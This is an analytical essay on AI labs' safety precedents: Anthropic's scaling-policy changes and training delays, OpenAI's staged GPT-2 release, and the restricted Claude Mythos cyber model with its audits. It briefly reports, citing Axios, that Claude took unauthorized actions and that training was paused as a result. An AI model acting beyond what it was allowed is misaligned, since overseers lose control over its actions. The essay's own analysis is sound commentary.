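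More recent events look like a race to the top, but it isn't clear that Anthropic started it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on models after finding that its upcoming Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that only days earlier Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions. It had also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

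Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to show which was more attuned to safety, without slowing down so much that customers left. That is close to what Anthropic's founders hoped for. But a wave of incidents with AI agents had just occurred, and OpenAI was the first to announce a pause. Fear of another incident would explain much of this competition even if Anthropic had set no example.

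### The promise to pause

The most important part of the 2023 policy was Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* calls this the policy's one unconditional promise. "Unconditional" is slightly too strong, because the original text allowed an exception in extreme emergencies, though a rival moving quickly did not by itself count as one.

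The policy affected what Anthropic built. The company developed better classifiers to meet the policy's third safety level, which it began applying to relevant models in May 2025. That month it also narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic removed the promise to pause in February 2026. The original can be compared with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July:

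| | 2023 policy | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | Not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | To carry out a company plan whatever rivals do |
| Safeguards for the most capable models | Binding on Anthropic, but largely undefined | Recommended to the whole industry; Anthropic won't commit to them alone |
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause | Pause only if Anthropic's leaders judge that certain conditions hold |

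Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to follow the stricter recommendations where it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

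Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. A single company may also be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place. The research organization RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

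These are serious reasons, and it would have been worse to keep the promise on paper while defining the higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. The promise was meant for situations where stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it because such a situation might arise. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while reckless ones went ahead, had "not yet arisen". Critics had predicted that competition would weaken the company's commitments, and they were right about the central one.

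In return, the new policy requires more public reporting. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it. The company also sets itself public goals. One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. So a goal that isn't binding can still lead to results, though Anthropic both chooses the goals and grades its own progress.

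Competition is better documented than commercial pressure as a cause of the retreat, because Anthropic gave competition as the reason. The Next Web pointed out in June 2026 that Anthropic had weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model on safety grounds, and then released a version of it four days before filing to sell shares to the public. That timing suggests commercial pressure, but the company might have released the model then anyway.

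### Where the safety researchers went

The researcher who found the copied policies too weak also estimated that Anthropic, when people are weighted by skill, had more AI safety talent than any other organization in 2024 and more than all the others combined by 2026. The researcher wrote that the AI safety community did not really exist independently of Anthropic. Others thought this was an exaggeration and pointed to the many organizations that work on safety elsewhere, especially on policy and public opinion.

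Even if the estimate is right, independent work may have grown. Suppose there were once 60 safety researchers outside Anthropic and 40 inside, and there are now 120 outside and 180 inside. The outsiders' share has fallen from 60% to 40%, but their number has doubled. The prediction that Anthropic would absorb much of the talent held up. It is impossible to tell whether there is less independent work than there would have been without Anthropic. A count of researchers by employer since 2021 would only be a start, because some of them might never have entered the field without Anthropic.

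Independence also matters because someone who works at Anthropic may find it harder to conclude that Anthropic is making things worse. Wei Dai similarly said he didn't invest because he expected owning shares to bias what he thought and said. Outside researchers have fewer conflicts of interest but often can't study the internals of the strongest models. They may also spend months on something a company already knows, because labs publish some findings late or not at all.

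### A critic and an investor

In 2025 a critic on the forum LessWrong called the founders "moderate accelerationists", people who speed up AI while giving safety as the reason. The critic said that Amodei's team at OpenAI had increased the computing power used for its language models about 10,000-fold in three years, on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway and that being ahead would give them time to make the models safe. The team then left and started a competitor. The critic thought each step had brought powerful AI so much closer that no later safety work could make up for it, and considered Anthropic less reckless than OpenAI in releasing models, but still reckless.

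The critic also doubted that anyone could hold the company to its mission. A trust meant to protect the public interest has the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, but recent appointments went to people known for expanding technology companies, including Reed Hastings of Netflix. Anthropic had also taken billions of dollars from Amazon, and Amodei had decided to seek money from Gulf states despite his misgivings.

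An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the factual claims were wrong, and said they would resign if the company crossed certain lines they had written down in advance. Another commenter objected to the critic's remedy, arguing that if people who worry about AI refuse to build it, the main effect is that it gets built by people who worry less. The commenter thought the refusal would also slow development, but considered this a smaller effect and doubted that it justified leaving the work to less worried people.

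Part of the critic's case doesn't apply to the founding of Anthropic, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 came before it. Whether the founding itself helped or harmed depends on what these researchers would have done otherwise. If they had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been one fewer lab, but OpenAI would have kept some of its best people and might have moved faster. If they had left for universities, the field would probably have slowed. The public evidence doesn't show which was more likely.

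Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic's first round, answered the critic himself. He accepted that it was fair to ask why someone so worried about AI would invest in it, but he didn't think his refusal would have stopped the company or slowed it much. He argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most of the scenarios he could imagine without his investment, venture capitalists funded Anthropic from the beginning. He didn't see the world in which he had declined "being obviously better", though he allowed that the difference might still become apparent.

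Tallinn also described his investments as a kind of hedge. He donates to AI safety and can give more when his shares rise. They rise most if AI advances quickly, which is also when he thinks safety work most needs donors. This argument holds even if his investment had no effect on Anthropic.

Tallinn's answer is fairly convincing about the money but much weaker as a defense of the company, because it assumes that Anthropic would have existed anyway, and the critic objects to its existence. His argument also limits the good he can claim. If venture capitalists would have supplied the same amount, his investment only gave the founders some early freedom from people who wanted a profit, and perhaps some credibility with recruits, though Tallinn wasn't sure about that. The freedom didn't last, since Anthropic was soon raising far larger sums from ordinary investors.

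### The six-week delay

In autumn 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under the current policy, a company reaches that threshold if its models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large amount of data. He said that no incident had caused the delay. The company had decided that the next generation needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time. The deleted promise would have required much the same thing, but Anthropic's leaders were now free to decide against a delay.

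*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists other measures that came with the delay. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It began moving more than 100 further technical staff, including several senior leads, from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment and asked Congress to require one for everyone, starting at 60 to 90 days.

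Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project modeled the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive and got a median delay of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

Both men may be right, because they are measuring different things. A six-week delay in pretraining could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google. But the company is delaying only that stage, and its researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods with existing models, so much of the progress continues. AI Futures estimates that each day of delayed pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by less than two hours.

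The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, because it applies again to every new frontier model. Lifland's median estimate is that using it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

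Stopping all work would be more effective than delaying one stage, but a lab acting alone can slow the field by no more than its lead. If Anthropic were going to develop some dangerous capability two months before anyone else, stopping completely for six weeks would delay the capability by six weeks. Stopping for a year would delay it by only two months, because the next lab would get there first. For the same reason, if Anthropic had never existed, the direct effect would be a two-month delay in this capability. Any larger effect, good or bad, has to come from changing what other companies and governments do.

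A modeled delay of two or three days is therefore a poor measure of everything Anthropic did in November. Six weeks spent protecting a model from thieves is useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. Amodei also presented the measures as a demonstration of the law he wants, and the estimate leaves out any effect on Congress or rivals. But it does show that the measures can't directly delay dangerous capabilities by much. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver ought to stop.

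The delay may also have set Anthropic back very little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an announcement this public would be risky to fake, because an employee might expose it. The announcement alone can't settle the question, but the outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to let work inside the company might be able to, if it lets them see the training schedule and publish what they find.

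Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at rival OpenAI, proposed in early December that developers commit not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help, though less than other ways of slowing down, and that companies could game the measurements. Pachocki didn't need the November delay to persuade him, because months earlier he and Amodei had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development. A better test of Anthropic's example would be whether another leading lab delays its own training without an incident forcing it to.

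## Withholding GPT-2 in 2019

Some of Anthropic's founders had already tried to set an example while they worked at OpenAI. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it declined to release the full version because people might misuse it. Amodei and Jack Clark, another future co-founder of Anthropic, helped write the announcement.

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue fairly coherently for a page or more. In its best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the animals seemed to have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. About half of the model's attempts on familiar topics were reasonable.

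OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. The phrase "too dangerous to release", which many people remember, isn't in the announcement.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). The larger versions wrote more coherent text.

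| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published a technical paper and asked for comments |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger versions with chosen partners; published samples from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Announced studies with four universities and research centers; published a model-sharing agreement for others to reuse |
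| November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it did not adopt staged release until May, as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) notes. Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from the next larger model, how soon others would build something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the version already released. The main account of the experiment is *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman and colleagues.

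By November other groups had released larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI finished its release schedule anyway, mainly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

### What each side predicted

OpenAI said that people might misuse models like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake posts on social media, or automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It knew that some researchers could copy the model, but expected that withholding it would at first limit how many did so and give the field more time to discuss what to do.

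Machine-learning researchers mostly disliked the decision, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to Georgetown University's research center CSET. The researchers' most testable prediction was that GPT-2 would be easy to copy. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that a copy would cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that with some trial and error. OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on 8 graphics processors, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so Howard assumed a copy would require renting 80 processors for a month. Howard expected another organization to need at least a couple of months to produce one.

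Howard thought a short delay was useful, much as security researchers warn people about a software flaw before publishing the details. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, and many of the people who would have to defend against it could not. He wrote that releasing the model would bring misuse sooner but withholding it would leave fewer defenses, and he didn't know which was worse. He was therefore unsure whether withholding it would help or harm overall, or by how much.

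Some critics feared that withholding GPT-2 would harm open science. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy suits destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but not deceptive ones. He argued that Photoshop does little harm because everyone knows photographs can be faked, and he expected the public to become just as skeptical of text. He also worried that other labs would follow OpenAI and stop sharing their code and models. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia told VentureBeat that the policy hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and would do little to stop malicious copying. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang in The Gradient, questioned the common assumption that wider access to AI is always good.

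Many critics also accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The lab had let a few journalists use the full model before researchers could, and EFF, a digital rights group, cited a "Brace for the robot apocalypse" headline. The exaggerated coverage doesn't prove that OpenAI withheld the model to get it. Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, conceded in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that outsiders couldn't rule out that motive, but thought the lab's questions about publishing risky research deserved an answer even if publicity was the main aim.

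### The studies between releases

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed news articles written by GPT-2. In their first results, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of GPT-2's better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would.

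Cornell researchers then compared three sizes of the model, with 200 people rating the output of each. The average credibility scores, out of 10, were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. OpenAI said the small increase over the 774-million version, which was already public, made it more inclined to release the full model.

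That was reasonable, but comparing each version only with the previous one can make every step look small. The full model scored 0.84 points above the 355-million version, more than four times the size of the last step. Credibility ratings also leave out much of what a propagandist needs. Rowan Zellers, who built a similar model at the University of Washington, pointed out in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that propaganda has to stay on message, and that people would still have to do a lot of work to make these models do that.

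A second team, at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism, fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, Marxist and anarchist texts. The resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. This showed that an extremist group with some technical skill could do the same, but the team didn't find a group that had done so.

OpenAI also built a detector that identified about 95% of the full model's text, but said this wasn't accurate enough to use alone. For example, if GPT-2 wrote 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website, and the detector were right 95% of the time about both human and machine text, it would catch 95 machine-written articles but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 16% of the flagged articles would be machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, the figure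 would be about 91%.

By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so. It acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat. This evidence is also limited because only partners had been given the full model, and the next largest had been public for only about three months. Still, the finding suggests that the smaller versions hadn't caused widespread harm.

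### The copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Copying the model was easy, as predicted, and Howard's guess about the timing was right. The groups made very different decisions about releasing their work.

Connor Leahy, a student using free computing time from Google, announced in June that he had trained a copy of the full model and would release it on July 1. He published his reasons and asked people to change his mind. An hour-long conversation with OpenAI staff did not convince him, but a conversation with an AI safety researcher did. Leahy decided that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

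The episode was encouraging but a weak test, because the copy was poor. In *Addendum*, Leahy reported that it scored 109.47 on one standard test of predicting text, where lower is better, while GPT-2 scored 8.63. He thought his model was probably less dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had already released, though someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better one.

Zellers's team built its model, Grover, to write and detect fake news. The largest version cost about $35,000 to train. The team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups after checking their applications. Zellers argued that defenders needed strong generators to study, and that Grover was the best detector of its own articles, with an accuracy of 92 to 97%. He still called the vetting "far from ideal", because it took a lot of time and his team had set the rules on its own.

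Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did release a full-size copy in August. They had no experience with language models and adapted Grover's published code, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported scores similar to the original's on most tests. They reasoned that many others could make a copy too and that such models were the best defense against fake text. They had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions, without success. Nobody can tell whether a conversation like Leahy's would have changed their minds.

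Withholding the full model therefore gave OpenAI a head start of about six months over the first comparable public version. One group's decision to publish was enough to end that head start, regardless of what the others had decided.

The students' copy also limited how useful the later studies could be. If the Cornell or Middlebury results had been alarming, OpenAI could have canceled the November release, but people would still have had that copy. Canceling would have been most effective before August, when OpenAI had few results to act on.

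### Clark's reckoning in 2024

In *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark reviewed the decision he had helped to make and defend. He wrote that all four misuses had happened, but mostly much later and with much better models. He also thought they had done less damage than OpenAI had feared, "at least so far". OpenAI hadn't listed the most disruptive use of language models, which was churning out low-grade content to make money.

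OpenAI was therefore right that people would misuse language models, but wrong about when and how much. The 2019 announcement gave no dates, so the evidence on timing comes partly from Clark's memory of what he and his colleagues thought was imminent. But withholding GPT-2 made sense only if they expected people to misuse GPT-2 itself or a similar model.

Clark's judgement about the size of the harm covers only the years to 2024. Models have become far more capable since, and the harm may have grown with them. Good evidence of that would be a rise in the number of people deceived, or in the money they lost, that investigators could trace to cheaper or more convincing text. A count of AI-written phishing messages wouldn't be enough, because some replace messages that criminals would otherwise have written by hand.

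Clark blamed the error partly on OpenAI having asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do, when few organizations had its skill. In his view, misuse spread when companies made the technology easy to use, through products such as ChatGPT. If he is right, OpenAI was careful at the wrong step, since it took nine months to release a model that required some programming skill to run, but later launched ChatGPT to the public all at once.

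He also thought OpenAI had produced too little evidence for its claims. It had studied synthetic news but had run no experiment to show that GPT-2 would help anyone impersonate people online.

Clark suspected that withholding the model had backfired. He thought other researchers saw OpenAI break with the custom of sharing and wanted to prove it wrong, so they built and released more similar models than they otherwise would have. His examples were Grover, the Brown students' copy and CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce.

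The students' account partly supports Clark, since they wrote that they were copying GPT-2 because OpenAI hadn't released it. But more copies don't necessarily mean more danger. If OpenAI had published everything in February, nobody would have needed a copy, and anyone who wanted to misuse the full model could have had it six months earlier. Showing that withholding backfired would take evidence that the copying had further effects, perhaps by teaching more people to train large models or by bringing forward models stronger than GPT-2. Clark offers none, so the verdict on his suspicion is *cannot be told*.

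Clark's argument about cost is stronger. He roughly estimates that training GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, because computing got cheaper and methods improved. If that 200-fold fall was steady, the cost halved about every eight months. Whatever OpenAI did, a hobbyist could soon have afforded to train a model that only a funded lab could afford in 2019. Clark concluded that "you cannot control a technology" that gets cheaper at that rate, and the experience left him warier of strict AI laws.

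This rules out secrecy as a lasting defense, but in 2019 OpenAI had claimed only that it was trying to gain time. It did gain some, though the direct effects, good or bad, were probably small. There was so little sign of misuse of the smaller versions that withholding the full model for six months can't have prevented much harm. The main harm was to independent researchers, who spent those months studying weaker versions unless OpenAI chose them as partners. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that the policy had slowed work on countermeasures more than copying.

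### The precedent and what companies did instead

The stronger defense of the staged release was that it served as practice. In August 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little because the work was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. In October, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) argued for shared rules.

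A few developers followed OpenAI's example that year. Besides Grover's makers, the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator, and Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model. Oren Etzioni, whose institute helped build Grover, praised OpenAI's intention but doubted that so much fanfare was needed.

Releasing a model in steadily larger sizes didn't catch on. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a 2026 retrospective, companies instead tested a finished model for dangerous behavior, trained it to refuse some requests, published a report on its risks and then released it. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API, which lets customers use a model that runs on the company's computers. The company can then watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

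An API also lets a company charge for every use and keep its methods from competitors, so it's hard to say how much of the move away from downloadable models was due to GPT-2's example and how much to the wish to make money. Zhang was right to fear that open science would suffer, but overestimated how much. Several leading labs became more secretive, but Meta published its LLaMA models, and open release survived. We can't tell whether withholding GPT-2 caused any of the new secrecy.

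Staged release can also fail because of weak security. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers and planned to publish the model itself later. Someone leaked it after 12 days. She notes that serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

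In a less noticed part of its 2019 policy, OpenAI shared the strongest version of GPT-2 with chosen partners before releasing it to the public. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos to selected organizations.

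## Restricting Claude Mythos in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws in software and work out how to attack them without human help. The company withheld the model from the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, and it began adding others in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*).

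Attackers can use such a model as easily as defenders can, but defenders who get it first can find and fix flaws before attackers have a tool good enough to find them. OpenAI's delay with GPT-2 gave people time without making clear what they should do with it, whereas Glasswing's partners had a definite job. *Introducing Project Glasswing*, by the Linux Foundation, a launch partner, made the case for the project from the standpoint of open-source software, which hospitals, banks and transport companies depend on. It said that maintainers were already under more strain than ever, and that a wave of flaws discovered by AI could be catastrophic for them.

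### How much time defenders need

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone confirms it and reports it to the program's maintainers, the maintainers write a patch, and users install it. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. Installing patches takes longer. According to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), companies' median time to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025.

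These figures give a rough estimate of the head start defenders need. If maintainers take 14 days to write a patch and a typical company takes 43 more to install it, the company stays exposed for 57 days after the flaw is reported. With a six-month head start (about 183 days), the company can close any flaw reported in the first 126 days. With a head start of less than 57 days, it can't close any flaw in time.

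Publishing a patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. One security firm told Axios that it had watched an attacker build a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the cybersecurity agencies of five countries warned on June 22 that the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks was shrinking from weeks to days or hours. Finding flaws faster than companies can install patches could therefore backfire, at least for companies that are slow to patch and for flaws that attackers wouldn't have found themselves.

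### The 6-to-18-month forecast

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, on April 23.

Whether GPT-5.5 counts as similar depends on the test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had both models attempt simulated attacks on corporate networks, including one with 32 steps called The Last Ones. In the first results, which Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported, Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No earlier model had completed it at all. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the later figures:

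| AISI test | Newer Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack | 3 of 10 runs | No completed run |
| Six shorter exercises that would take an expert over eight hours each | All six, every time | Five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted a limit on the model's output |

Ten runs per model are too few to show which is better at The Last Ones. If the two were equally good and completed nine of the 20 runs between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence that Mythos was ahead, since no model had completed it before. Mythos also came first on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of turning flaws into working attacks, though Anthropic had supported the development of both. But GPT-5.5 beat Mythos on a range of AISI's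 shorter exercises. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenses, and the models began with access to them, so these results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, thought GPT-5.5 and Mythos were comparable. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), he added that GPT-5.5 was generally available and pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from its user.

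Anthropic correctly predicted that a rival would release a similar model, but GPT-5.5 came out in about a tenth of the shortest time Anthropic had forecast. The error matters because the length of the head start was the whole point of restricting Mythos. Evidence that GPT-5.5 was far worse than Mythos at attacking real, defended systems would change this verdict.

Defenders had somewhat more than sixteen days. By late May, Anthropic had spent some months scanning open-source software with Mythos, so the scanning probably started before the announcement. OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public GPT-5.5 and kept a less guarded version for vetted defenders, so attackers couldn't freely use its full abilities. But attackers weren't waiting for either model. Google's threat researchers confirmed that someone had used an AI model to find an unknown flaw and use it to get past two-factor login,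 which Resilient Cyber called the first documented case of its kind.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

By May 22 the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

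The public record is much fuller for open-source software. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 projects, and six outside firms did most of the human review of the results. Of 1,752 reviewed flaws that Mythos had rated serious, 1,587 (91%) were real and 1,094 (62%) were both real and serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

Later counts cover flaws of every severity, so the May figures need to do the same. A post on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026) preserves what Anthropic's public dashboard showed on May 22, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard on November 2:

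| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The November totals include flaws that other Claude models found. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of patches grew more than sixfold, but the backlog tripled.

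Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes the details of a flaw, and much of that time remained. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The 90-day explanation no longer applies. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, 61% of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some never needed one, because Anthropic had forwarded 1,129 reports unchecked at the maintainers' request, and some of those were bound to be false alarms. Overload best explains the later figures. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that finding a flaw used to cost about as much as fixing one, because both took the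 same skilled people. AI has made finding flaws much cheaper without doing the same for checking and fixing them.

Companies fixing their own code have been much faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could use, to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than twenty times as many as the maintainers had patched by then. So many defenders were held back by a shortage of staff with the time and authority to change the code, which access to Mythos wouldn't have fixed.

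### Schneier's objections and the outside audits

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". He wrote that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, that almost none of the flaws it had found had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release.

AISI's first results support Schneier's comparison with GPT-5.5, but Mythos did better in AISI's later results and in the tests of building attacks. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that without the missing data, he couldn't know that Mythos was no better. Schneier was right about the number of patches in open-source software, though that number excludes what companies such as Mozilla fixed in their own products.

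Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, since describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. To partly make up for the secrecy, it published a ledger with a coded fingerprint for each finding. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to see whether the company has altered them.

The ledger also let outsiders look for mistakes. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches while its ledger marked only 202 flaws as fixed (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November the gap had widened to 629 against 217. Silent patches might account for some of it, but Anthropic's published explanations don't reconcile the two numbers.

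Other comparisons in the audits are less fair to Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which gives a success rate of 0.6%. But Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of those findings to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't been told about.

The audits also suggest that Claude overrated the severity of its findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a worse result from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the 34 reports Stenberg had assessed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

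That can be consistent with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, because the claim covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed and includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers didn't think worth fixing. By November Anthropic had sent 63% of its reports to maintainers without that review. It had also launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This helps Anthropic report flaws faster but shifts the checking to maintainers, who already had too much to do.

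Some of the flaws would have been fixed without Mythos. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck notes that another company, AISLE, found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report. The longer Anthropic takes to report a flaw, the more likely it is that someone else will fix it first.

VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. But the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the dangerous flaws before attackers got to them, so it is weak evidence for either explanation. It is more useful as evidence on whether disclosure backfired, because it suggests that publishing these flaws hasn't given attackers many new ways in.

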